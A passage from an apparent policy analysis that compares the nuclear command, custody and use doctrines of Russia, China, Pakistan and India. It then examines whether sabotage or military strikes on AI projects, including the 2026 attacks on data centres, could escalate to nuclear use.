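| | Russia | China | Pakistan | India |
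|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the warheads | Missile and submarine crews; the 12th Main Directorate for most non-strategic warheads | Base 67 of the Rocket Force; the navy's role is unclear | The Strategic Plans Division (SPD) | Reportedly two civilian agencies, each with part of every warhead; this may have changed |
| Who holds the codes | The General Staff | Unknown | Probably the SPD | Unknown; no public evidence of unblocking codes |
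| Mated in peacetime? | Yes for silo missiles and submarines at sea; no for bombers and most non-strategic weapons | Mostly no; perhaps up to 34 warheads | No | Mostly no; perhaps about 12 warheads on one submarine |
| Rough time to launch | Minutes for silo missiles, longer for stored weapons | Hours to more than a day from storage; minutes if mated | Probably hours or longer | Probably hours or longer; perhaps minutes from a loaded submarine |
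| What outsiders could see beforehand | Almost nothing before a silo launch; bombers loading, submarines leaving port | Warhead trains and convoys, launchers leaving garrison, unless concealed | Warhead convoys, missile units moving towards the front | Submarines leaving port, but not whether they are armed |
| If leaders are cut off | Reserve posts and Perimeter can order retaliation under set conditions | No known predelegation; reserve command posts, fully staffed only on alert | Unclear; partial predelegation is possible once weapons are in the field | Alternate chains of command, whose members are secret |

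Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of them are Russian or American. China and India may have started to keep a few on high alert occasionally.

### How well each system handles the four failures

Storing warheads apart from their missiles gives China, Pakistan and India good protection against an accidental nuclear launch in peacetime, but less in a crisis, when technicians would be attaching warheads in a hurry. Russia has to rely on safe design and careful handling, because its silo missiles always have their warheads attached.

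China and India also have strong safeguards against unauthorised use in peacetime. Russia's codes and blocked command network would probably stop a missile crew from launching without authorisation, but would do much less to stop the General Staff. Pakistan's safeguards are similarly weak against the leaders of its army.

It is less clear how well the three states that store their warheads could prevent unauthorised use after dispersing them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) attributes China's safety record partly to "reliable technical means", which it credits with preventing unauthorised launches. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) uses the same phrase. The phrase might refer to coded locks, but it could also refer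 to alarms and tracking equipment. Both documents apply it to storage, transport and training without mentioning missiles on alert, which would need locks most.

Russia is the most exposed to a false warning, because the other three cannot answer one at once with stored weapons.

Even so, a false report can lead a government to start preparing its weapons. *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture* (Lavoy, 2007) describes a scare on 27 May 1998, the day before Pakistan's first nuclear test. Pakistani officials reported an unidentified F-16 fighter over Pakistan. India had no F-16s, so they suspected Israel. Pakistan deployed its Ghauri missiles the same day, and went to maximum alert that night after a report of unusual aircraft movements in India. No attack came. Lavoy does not say that the missiles carried nuclear warheads, and Pakistan had barely organised its nuclear forces then. A similar scare today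 could prompt the SPD to release warheads.

### Why no brake stops a deliberate order

None of the four systems prevents a nuclear strike that the country's leaders want. The safeguards stop people who lack something they need for a launch, such as the warhead, the code or a colleague's cooperation. Leaders with authority over the whole chain of command can order others to provide all of these.

Suppose a disloyal officer needs a warhead, its code and a colleague's help, and has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting each. The officer would succeed one time in 1,000, and adding another lock of the same quality would reduce this to one in 10,000. The extra lock would not hinder a leader who ordered a launch, because the custodians, code holders and crew all have instructions to obey a valid order.

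Rules that require several people to approve a launch can help, but only if those people feel free to disagree. In China the same person normally heads both bodies that must approve it, and in India the prime minister may have the final say. Officers could also refuse to carry out an order, but no government can plan on that, and each has trained its officers to obey.

Leaders may also remove safeguards long before they decide whether to use a weapon. According to Lavoy, Pakistan reportedly dispersed its nuclear weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Musharraf later wrote that the United States would have used an invasion to destroy them. Nobody reported that Pakistan mated warheads with missiles during the standoff with India that followed, so the dispersal was probably meant to protect the weapons. Even so, an authorised order to disperse weapons weakens the safeguards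 against theft and unauthorised use.

### Russia: a "critical threat" and attacks on nuclear infrastructure

Custody and codes can't show what leaders would choose to do, so this section also looks at what they have said. Russia's current doctrine dates from 19 November 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry published the official English text as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

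Russia reserves the right to reply with nuclear weapons if an enemy uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons against it or its allies. It also reserves the right to use them against a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity, though its doctrine does not define "critical". *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (Kacprzyk, 2024) notes that the earlier threshold, in place from 2010, covered only conventional attacks on Russia that threatened "the very existence of a state". The new threshold is lower on paper, because a country can lose territory without ceasing to exist.

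A separate list sets out the conditions that make nuclear use possible, including warning of a missile attack or a massive air attack. Another condition is an adversary's actions against critically important state or military infrastructure, if disabling it "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". A power station would therefore count only if Russia's nuclear forces depended on it. But "actions" could include sabotage or a cyberattack, and the condition does not require the adversary to have intended any harm to the nuclear forces.

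Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 arguably met this condition, although aircraft may not count as infrastructure. Russia replied with conventional weapons. This was consistent with its doctrine, which lists conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use but does not oblige the president to act. Russia also has a formal principle of keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of any nuclear use. The conditions are therefore, deliberately, a poor guide to what Russia would do in a particular case.

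Russia also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in it or supports it. The president may, but doesn't have to, tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons or has decided to, so a warning might come before a launch.

### China: no first use, and the question of conventional attack

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promises never to use them, or threaten to, against countries that have none. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that none of the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has pledged not to use them first. China proposed a no-first-use treaty to those four in 1994, and again supported talks on a mutual pledge in 2024.

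It is unclear whether China's no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. On a plain reading it does, since that reply would be first use. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Chinese officials have privately said in the past that China reserves the right to make one. The U.S. Department of Defense also thinks China might consider a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command system.

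Some Chinese experts have argued that China's response to an attack would depend on its effects. In interviews in 2014, several suggested that China might respond with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack spread radiation or destroyed China's ability to retaliate. They were less sure about attacks on command posts, because some of these matter much more to the nuclear forces than others. Some also indicated that the government had already decided what it would do but would not announce it.

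Harvard's Belfer Center calls this position "limited ambiguity" and attributes it mainly to a wish to deter the United States from attacking China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Risks and Realities of China's Nuclear Forces* gives the ambiguity less weight, noting that only a few Chinese analysts have suggested such an exception and that Chinese strategists believe the pledge holds.

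The private remarks are weak evidence of what China would do, because they benefit China whether or not it means them. They make American planners hesitate, and China can make them without withdrawing its pledge. The pledge is not strong evidence either, since nobody could hold China to it in a war. China's leaders would have a powerful reason to break it if conventional missiles were destroying their warhead stores and they thought they were about to lose the ability to retaliate.

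A larger Chinese force might reduce this pressure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that leaders who worry less about their arsenal surviving an attack may be less likely to overreact. If so, China's build-up has mixed effects, because putting warheads in silos removes an obstacle to launch, but having more weapons that could survive an attack gives leaders less reason to fire early.

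Analysts also doubt that China would keep the pledge if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The U.S. Department of Defense judges that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. The Bulletin's analysts think China's threshold for using nuclear weapons is probably high, and they see its heavy investment in non-nuclear forces as a sign that its leaders want to keep the threshold high.

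### Pakistan: four thresholds, later disowned

Pakistan does not rule out using nuclear weapons first. Lavoy reported in 2007 that it had not formally declared when it would use them, and that its leaders had described them only in general terms as a last resort. Prime Minister Bhutto spoke in 1974 of a time when "our backs are to the wall", and Musharraf said in April 2002 that Pakistan would have to consider nuclear use if it faced extinction.

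General Kidwai, the head of the SPD, was more specific in January 2002, when he spoke to two Italian physicists during the standoff with India. He said Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake, and listed four ways in which India could bring this about:

- conquering a large part of Pakistan's territory
- destroying a large part of its land or air forces
- strangling its economy
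- destabilising it politically or creating large-scale internal subversion

Pakistani military officials later told the physicists that these remarks were "purely academic" and that such decisions belonged to political leaders. The list therefore can't be treated as official policy, though it came from the person best placed to know the plans.

Lavoy takes the economic threshold to mean mainly a naval blockade, or Indian dams that could dry up or flood the plains of Punjab. He thinks Pakistan would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons over economic pressure or internal unrest without a wider war. He also thinks Kidwai was vague on purpose, because exact limits would show India how far it could safely go.

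Kidwai's list does not include attacks on nuclear sites, but Pakistan has threatened to retaliate for such an attack. During a crisis over Kashmir in the early 1990s, its leaders feared that India and Israel would attack the uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. They warned India that if this happened, Pakistan would attack Indian nuclear facilities near Bombay. Lavoy does not specify which weapons they had in mind.

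### India: retaliation only, with one exception

The Indian Prime Minister's Office (2003) said in a press release that India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on Indian forces "anywhere", and that the retaliation will be "massive".

The word "anywhere" matters because of Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile. If Pakistan used one against Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, India's condition for nuclear retaliation would be met. It is doubtful that an Indian prime minister would respond to one battlefield explosion by destroying Pakistani cities, since Pakistan could then destroy Indian cities. Pakistani planners might count on that hesitation, while Indian leaders hope the threat of massive retaliation will deter Pakistan from using the missile at all.

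India makes an exception for a major attack with biological or chemical weapons, to which it may reply with nuclear weapons. The exception comes directly after a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, and begins with "However", so it seems to cover attacks by non-nuclear states too. The policy makes no exception for conventional attacks, even on India's nuclear forces, and does not mention cyberattacks.

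### Where policy and physical arrangements conflict

Russia's doctrine calls for part of its nuclear forces to be ready at all times, and its silo missiles and submarines meet that requirement. The doctrine also calls for central command over nuclear weapons outside Russian territory, which matches official claims that Russia controls any warheads in Belarus.

Russia's control arrangements fit its stated policy less well for limited nuclear use. Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons first in some conventional wars, but keeps most of the smaller weapons suited to this in storage. The command system for its fastest weapons was built mainly for retaliation, and staff would have to generate the "missile attack" signal by hand if no missiles were coming. A determined president could overcome both obstacles, but they suggest that a limited strike would take longer to prepare than a full retaliation,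 and that other governments might see some of the preparations. The doctrine leaves the decision to the president, although the General Staff may be able to act without him.

China's storage of warheads fits its no-first-use pledge well, but its newer weapons fit it less well. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* finds growing Chinese interest in tactical nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon thinks China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. China could use these to retaliate in proportion to a small attack, but they would also suit a limited first strike. The pledge has stayed the same while China's forces have changed a great deal, so it gives outsiders little warning of new capabilities.

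The conflict between how weapons are controlled and when the government says it would use them is sharpest in Pakistan. It threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion, yet on an ordinary day it has none ready to fire. Its short-range Nasr missile is also hard to reconcile with using nuclear weapons only as a last resort, because it is most useful early in an invasion, before India has conquered a large part of the country. Either Pakistan would use Nasr sooner than its leaders' statements imply, or it built the missile mainly to make India believe it would.

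Divided custody suited India's promise to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, but made it harder to guarantee that the retaliation would be massive. Loading complete weapons onto submarines would make retaliation more certain and would not by itself break the promise. An observer who sees a warhead mounted on its missile can therefore infer that India could fire sooner, but not that it intends to fire first.

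## What the controls imply about the response to a strike on an AI project

None of the four states mentions AI projects in its declared conditions for using nuclear weapons. A government considering a strike on an AI project would have to judge the target state's likely response from other evidence, including the controls that restrain its use of nuclear weapons. Much of the discussion of such strikes goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

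### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to see a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a threat to their survival. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Governments that expected this might not try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

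The attacks would escalate in steps, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) summarises as follows:

1. covert sabotage, for example to spoil the training of a model
2. open cyberattacks
3. physical attacks, for example on data centres
4. wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI

The rival could back down at any step. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds to the list of possible attacks tactical nuclear strikes on AI sites and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics over a wide area. Delaney considers these far less likely than cyberattacks, but they mean that either the attacker or the target might be the first to use a nuclear weapon.

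The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, agrees that states will not stand by, but doubts that the threat would work. The main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that companies approach this point gradually, that foreign governments would struggle to see when a rival had reached it, and that they might then have too little time to act. It also expects that sabotage would only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. An attacker who could not stop a project by sabotage might threaten broader punishment instead, which would be much more likely to escalate.

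Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, criticised the proposal in the month it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The researchers argue that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. They also argue that neither could know exactly how close the other was to a dangerous advance, so both would watch for one with "an intensity verging on paranoia". If they are right about the number of targets, a serious attempt to stop a rival would be a very large attack, which the rival might easily mistake for the start of a general war.

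Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed steps, inspections and talks would make a panicked attack less likely. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a red line doesn't have to be precise, since no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has not specified exactly what would provoke retaliation.

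Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage of AI projects to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. It makes an exception for a rival whose AI was clearly improving itself at an explosive rate, because leaders might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

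Delaney estimates probabilities for the steps in the proposal, taking China as the attacker and the United States as the target. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack seriously enough to delay American AI by six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. They also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These estimates are one person's guesses. Delaney points out that the same logic applies if the two countries swap roles.

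It is not clear whether a policy of threatening sabotage would make nuclear war more or less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that both deterrence and an unrestrained race raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but does not determine which raises it more.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain (RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*). Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader (Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026)). It attacked Bahrain again in April, when its Revolutionary Guard said it was targeting data centres that supported enemy military and intelligence operations (News On AIR's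 *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026)).

These attacks did lasting damage. Six months later, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon could not recover some customers' data and that its Bahrain operation was effectively offline. But Iran does not seem to have been trying to slow American AI development, and it did not hit American territory. The United States was already at war with Iran, so its response to these strikes can't be separated from the rest of its campaign.

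Ukraine's attacks on Russia in October 2026 are a closer match. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point announced on 9 October that it had disabled several modules of the largest data centre of Yandex, a Russian internet company, in the Kaluga region (Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026)). Drones also hit Yandex sites at Sasovo and, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*, at Vladimir. On 14 October they struck a very large data centre that the state bank Sberbank was building in the Saratov region. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* says the attacks were apparently aimed at Russia's plans to develop its own AI. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* reports a later strike on that ministry's data centre, which suggests that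 AI was not the only target.

Russia responded with conventional weapons and administrative measures. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a data centre of the Ukrainian telecommunications company Datagroup (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)). The strike may not have been retaliation, because Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres since mid-September. In early November President Putin ordered the owners of private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity to keep the country's computer systems running (Stan's *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească* (2026)). Russia is not known to have changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

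So at least one nuclear-armed state has suffered physical attacks on important AI sites on its own territory without using nuclear weapons. But Russia had less to lose than China or the United States would. Its AI industry was already short of chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), and nobody thought it was about to build superintelligence. Ukraine also attacked with drones, in the fifth year of a war in which Russia had many conventional ways to hit back. An American missile attack on Chinese data centres in peacetime would be a much harder test of nuclear restraint.

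### Unauthorised launch

A strike on an AI project could lead to nuclear use in four ways: an unauthorised launch, a false warning, accidental damage to nuclear forces, or a deliberate order.

Unauthorised launch is the least likely of these. Destroying a data centre does not unlock any weapon, and it gives a missile commander far less reason to fire than an attack on the commander's own base would. The peacetime codes and blocked command network would also still restrain Russian missile crews, and most warheads in the other three states would still be in storage.

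The risk would rise if leaders responded to the strike by putting their nuclear forces on alert, because China, Pakistan and India would then depend on locks and codes that outsiders know little about.

### False warning during a real attack

Past false alarms came from faulty software, an unannounced training exercise and perhaps a research rocket. Nobody was attacking, and officers had good reason to doubt what they saw. During a missile attack on data centres, the sensors would correctly report real missiles, and any mistake would be about what the missiles carried or where they were going. Checking one sensor against another catches many false alarms, but it would not reveal this kind of mistake.

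Russia is the most likely of the four to mistake a conventional strike on AI projects for a nuclear attack. In 1983 Petrov dismissed an alarm partly because he expected a real American attack to involve many more missiles, but an attack on hundreds of AI sites might look large enough. A massive conventional air attack could also meet one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine. If Podvig is right that Russia's command system normally waits for nuclear explosions before allowing a launch, that rule would be the most important safeguard, because conventional warheads would not cause any. If Blair's account of launch on warning still holds, leaders would have only minutes to realise that the attack was conventional.

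China keeps most of its warheads in storage, which protects them from being launched by this mistake, but any already on silo missiles would be at risk. Chinese companies build data centres in the country's north and west, where electricity is cheap, and the three new silo fields are in the northern deserts. Officers tracking a missile towards a data centre near one of these fields might not know until the last minutes which of the two it would hit.

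In Pakistan and India, the likelier result of a false warning is a decision to release and disperse warheads.

### Damage to shared power, cables and sensors

James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the word "entanglement" for overlaps between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. His main concern is equipment that serves both, such as early-warning satellites and communications links. A state might attack this equipment to win a conventional war, and its enemy might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

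An AI-related strike could have the same effect through the electricity grid and telecommunications cables. A large data centre needs both, so cutting them is an obvious way to stop it without bombing the building. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes cutting fibre-optic cables and damaging grid connections. A radar station or command post that used the same lines would lose them too. Important military sites have their own generators and several communications links, so one cut cable should not disable them. But duty officers would see a link fail during an attack on their country and would not know whether the enemy had intended it.

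The attacks of October 2026 came close to sites connected with nuclear weapons. Ukraine's military reported hitting a centre for eliminating intercontinental missiles in the same announcements as the strike on Yandex, and the attack on Sberbank's data centre also targeted nearby energy facilities (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026)). The Kaluga and Saratov regions also have silos for intercontinental missiles, at Kozelsk and Tatishchevo respectively. The strikes are not known to have affected either missile base, but they show that AI targets may be close to nuclear ones.

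A Chinese brigade that lost contact with the Central Military Commission (CMC) would have no order to fire and probably no warheads, so damaged cables would make a launch less likely, at least until officers could deliver orders in person. In Russia, the same damage could make a launch more likely, because silence from the leadership is one of the conditions for a reserve command post to retaliate. It could also meet the condition in Russia's doctrine about attacks on infrastructure.

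A Pakistani missile battery that was cut off would be dangerous only if it had both complete weapons and the codes. India would rely on its alternate chains of command.

Governments could reduce entanglement by building data centres far from military bases and important power lines, as Delaney suggests for those who want AI projects to remain open to sabotage. But a government that wanted to protect its AI projects might put them in hardened sites with military-grade power and communications. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make it more resilient. Moving data centres onto protected military sites would bring them closer to nuclear forces, though dispersing them need not.

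### A deliberate order

The controls do not stop a leader from deliberately ordering a nuclear strike, so leaders' motives matter more here than the controls do. Leaders would usually have little reason to answer a strike on an AI project with nuclear weapons. The strike would leave their nuclear forces intact, and they could retaliate with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. A nuclear response would also put their own cities at risk over computers they could eventually replace.

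Leaders might think differently if they believed that their country's independence depended on AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that America's adversaries could think it worth risking nuclear war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The paper is about governments that might attack an American project, but the same belief could influence the victim of an attack. Chinese leaders who thought their AI programme was their only protection against American domination might see its destruction as the first stage of an attempt to defeat them.

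If a strike led China to consider using nuclear weapons, its storage of warheads would give other governments some hours to negotiate, and its no-first-use pledge would give Chinese officials an argument against firing. Russia could launch its silo missiles without that delay. Pakistan and India are not leading AI developers, so an AI-related strike on either would probably be a small part of a larger war, and the rest of that war would matter more to their leaders than the loss of a data centre.

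### What warhead convoys would reveal

Suppose the United States has attacked several Chinese data centres, and the next day American satellites detect an unusual number of convoys leaving warhead stores. China may be preparing to fire, or it may be moving the warheads because it fears that the stores are the next target. The convoys may also be routine, and analysts may be noticing more of them because they are looking harder than usual.

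Bayes' rule shows how much the sighting should change an analyst's mind. For each explanation, the analyst multiplies its probability before the sighting by the chance of seeing such convoys if that explanation were true, then divides the result by the sum of these results for all the explanations. All the starting figures in this table are invented.

| What China's leaders are doing | Probability before the sighting | Chance of seeing unusual convoys | Product | Probability after the sighting |
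|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to fire | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Protecting the warheads as a precaution | 38% | 70% | 26.6% | 85% |
| Nothing out of the ordinary | 60% | 5% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 31.2% | 100% |

The sighting raises the probability that China is preparing to fire from 2 to about 5 per cent. That is a serious increase, but nearly all of it comes from the third explanation becoming less likely. The convoys hardly help to distinguish preparation from precaution, because both involve moving warheads in much the same way. Precaution was 19 times as likely as preparation before the sighting and is still about 17 times as likely after it.

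If the United States responded by bombing the convoys, it would be wrong about China's intentions in about 19 cases out of 20. It would also be attacking China's nuclear deterrent, which could give Chinese leaders a new reason to fire.

The analyst's starting assumptions affect the estimate more than the convoy sighting does. Suppose the first attack had also damaged a silo field, so the analyst began with 20 per cent for preparing to fire, 50 per cent for precaution and 30 per cent for nothing unusual. After the same sighting, the analyst would put the chance that China was preparing to fire at about 30 per cent. To separate the explanations, the analyst would need evidence much more common under one than under the others, such as an intercepted firing order. With the figures in the table, further evidence ten times as likely if China was preparing to fire as under either other explanation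 would raise the chance that it was doing so from 5 per cent to about 35 per cent.

Seeing no convoys would be mildly reassuring, lowering the probability of preparation from 2 to about 0.6 per cent. But this assumes satellites would see the convoys 80 per cent of the time, which is too high if the Rocket Force hides them well or already has enough warheads in regional stores.

The method gives almost no result for Russia's silo missiles, because the silos would look the same in satellite images whether or not Russia was about to fire. An analyst who put the chance of a launch at 2 per cent before seeing the images would still put it at 2 per cent afterwards. Bombers loading weapons or submarines leaving port would be visible, but Russia might do either to protect the bombers and submarines. As China puts more warheads on its own silo missiles, its warhead convoys will also become weaker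 evidence of whether it is about to fire.

### Do brakes make an AI-related strike safer?

When China or Pakistan keeps its warheads in storage, a panicked nuclear response in the first minutes after a strike is nearly impossible. This gives a military planner some reason for confidence. If the target could not fire a nuclear weapon for hours, the attacker could hit its data centres, stop, and explain that the attack was over.

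But the planner would be relying on how the target behaves in peacetime. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. By then China might have spent days or weeks mating warheads with its missiles, which would remove much of the delay that made the strike look safe.

A planner who relied on China's warheads being in storage might also want to keep them there by bombing the roads and railways around the depots or disrupting the CMC's communications. The strike would then also be an attack on China's ability to retaliate, and a deliberate nuclear response would be much more likely.

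Confidence could also lead to more strikes. If storage halved the chance that any one strike led to nuclear use, but governments therefore carried out three strikes instead of one, the overall risk of nuclear use would be greater. There is no good evidence about how governments would behave.

Controls that slow or prevent nuclear use therefore make a given strike somewhat less dangerous if the target country is at peace, has its warheads in storage and can see that its nuclear forces are safe. This hardly applies to Russia, and the controls are a poor reason to choose a strike in the first place.

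### Would states loosen their brakes in advance?

A state that expects an attack may prepare for it by keeping more warheads mated to their delivery systems, adopting launch on warning, or authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. According to an article in Lawfare, countries would take big risks to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike if nuclear deterrence were undermined by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Edward Geist of RAND, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018), similarly said that new AI capabilities might make people think they would lose if they hesitated.

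The nearest precedent is Pakistan's Nasr missile, which suggests that a state expecting a conventional attack may accept weaker controls on its nuclear weapons. But Nasr is meant to stop the tanks that Pakistan fears, whereas mounting warheads on missiles would not protect a data centre from a cyberattack. A government would have reason to loosen its nuclear controls because of a threat to an AI project mainly if it wanted to threaten nuclear retaliation for such an attack, or if it thought its nuclear forces would be hit at the same time.

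States can also respond to such fears without weakening their controls. They can build more missiles, harden command posts or add backup communications, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

There is no public evidence that any of the four states has loosened its nuclear controls because of AI. China began building its silo fields five years before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal. Fear of AI could become another motive for China's nuclear build-up, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from China's fear of American weapons and missile defences.

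The fear would be strongest if advanced AI could destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise think that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. For example, much of China's deterrent depends on concealment, which it would lose if AI could reliably track mobile launchers. AI could also help an attacker find regional warhead stores or penetrate command networks.

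Others doubt that this would work well enough. Researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, think AI probably will not end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would have to eliminate nearly all of a state's ability to retaliate. Delaney points out that states can physically disconnect their command systems from outside networks, and that even an ambitious attack with tiny AI-guided drones might leave dozens of warheads usable. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give rivals time to adapt.

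These replies are persuasive for Russia, which has a large arsenal in silos, on mobile launchers and at sea. They are weaker for China, India and Pakistan, whose arsenals are smaller and mostly in storage. An attacker might not have to find every missile if it could keep the stored warheads from reaching them. Merely suspecting that AI could disarm them might also lead these countries' leaders to decide that storing warheads separately from missiles had become too risky. That decision would remove a check on the weapons' use even if the suspicion was wrong.

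A state that was falling behind in AI would feel this fear most, and would also be the most tempted to attack a rival's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stopping its rivals in other ways. A state planning such an attack would expect retaliation and might mate or disperse its nuclear weapons first. Its rival would then see warheads moving before any data centre had been hit and, like the analyst in the example, would have trouble telling whether the state was protecting them or preparing to use them.
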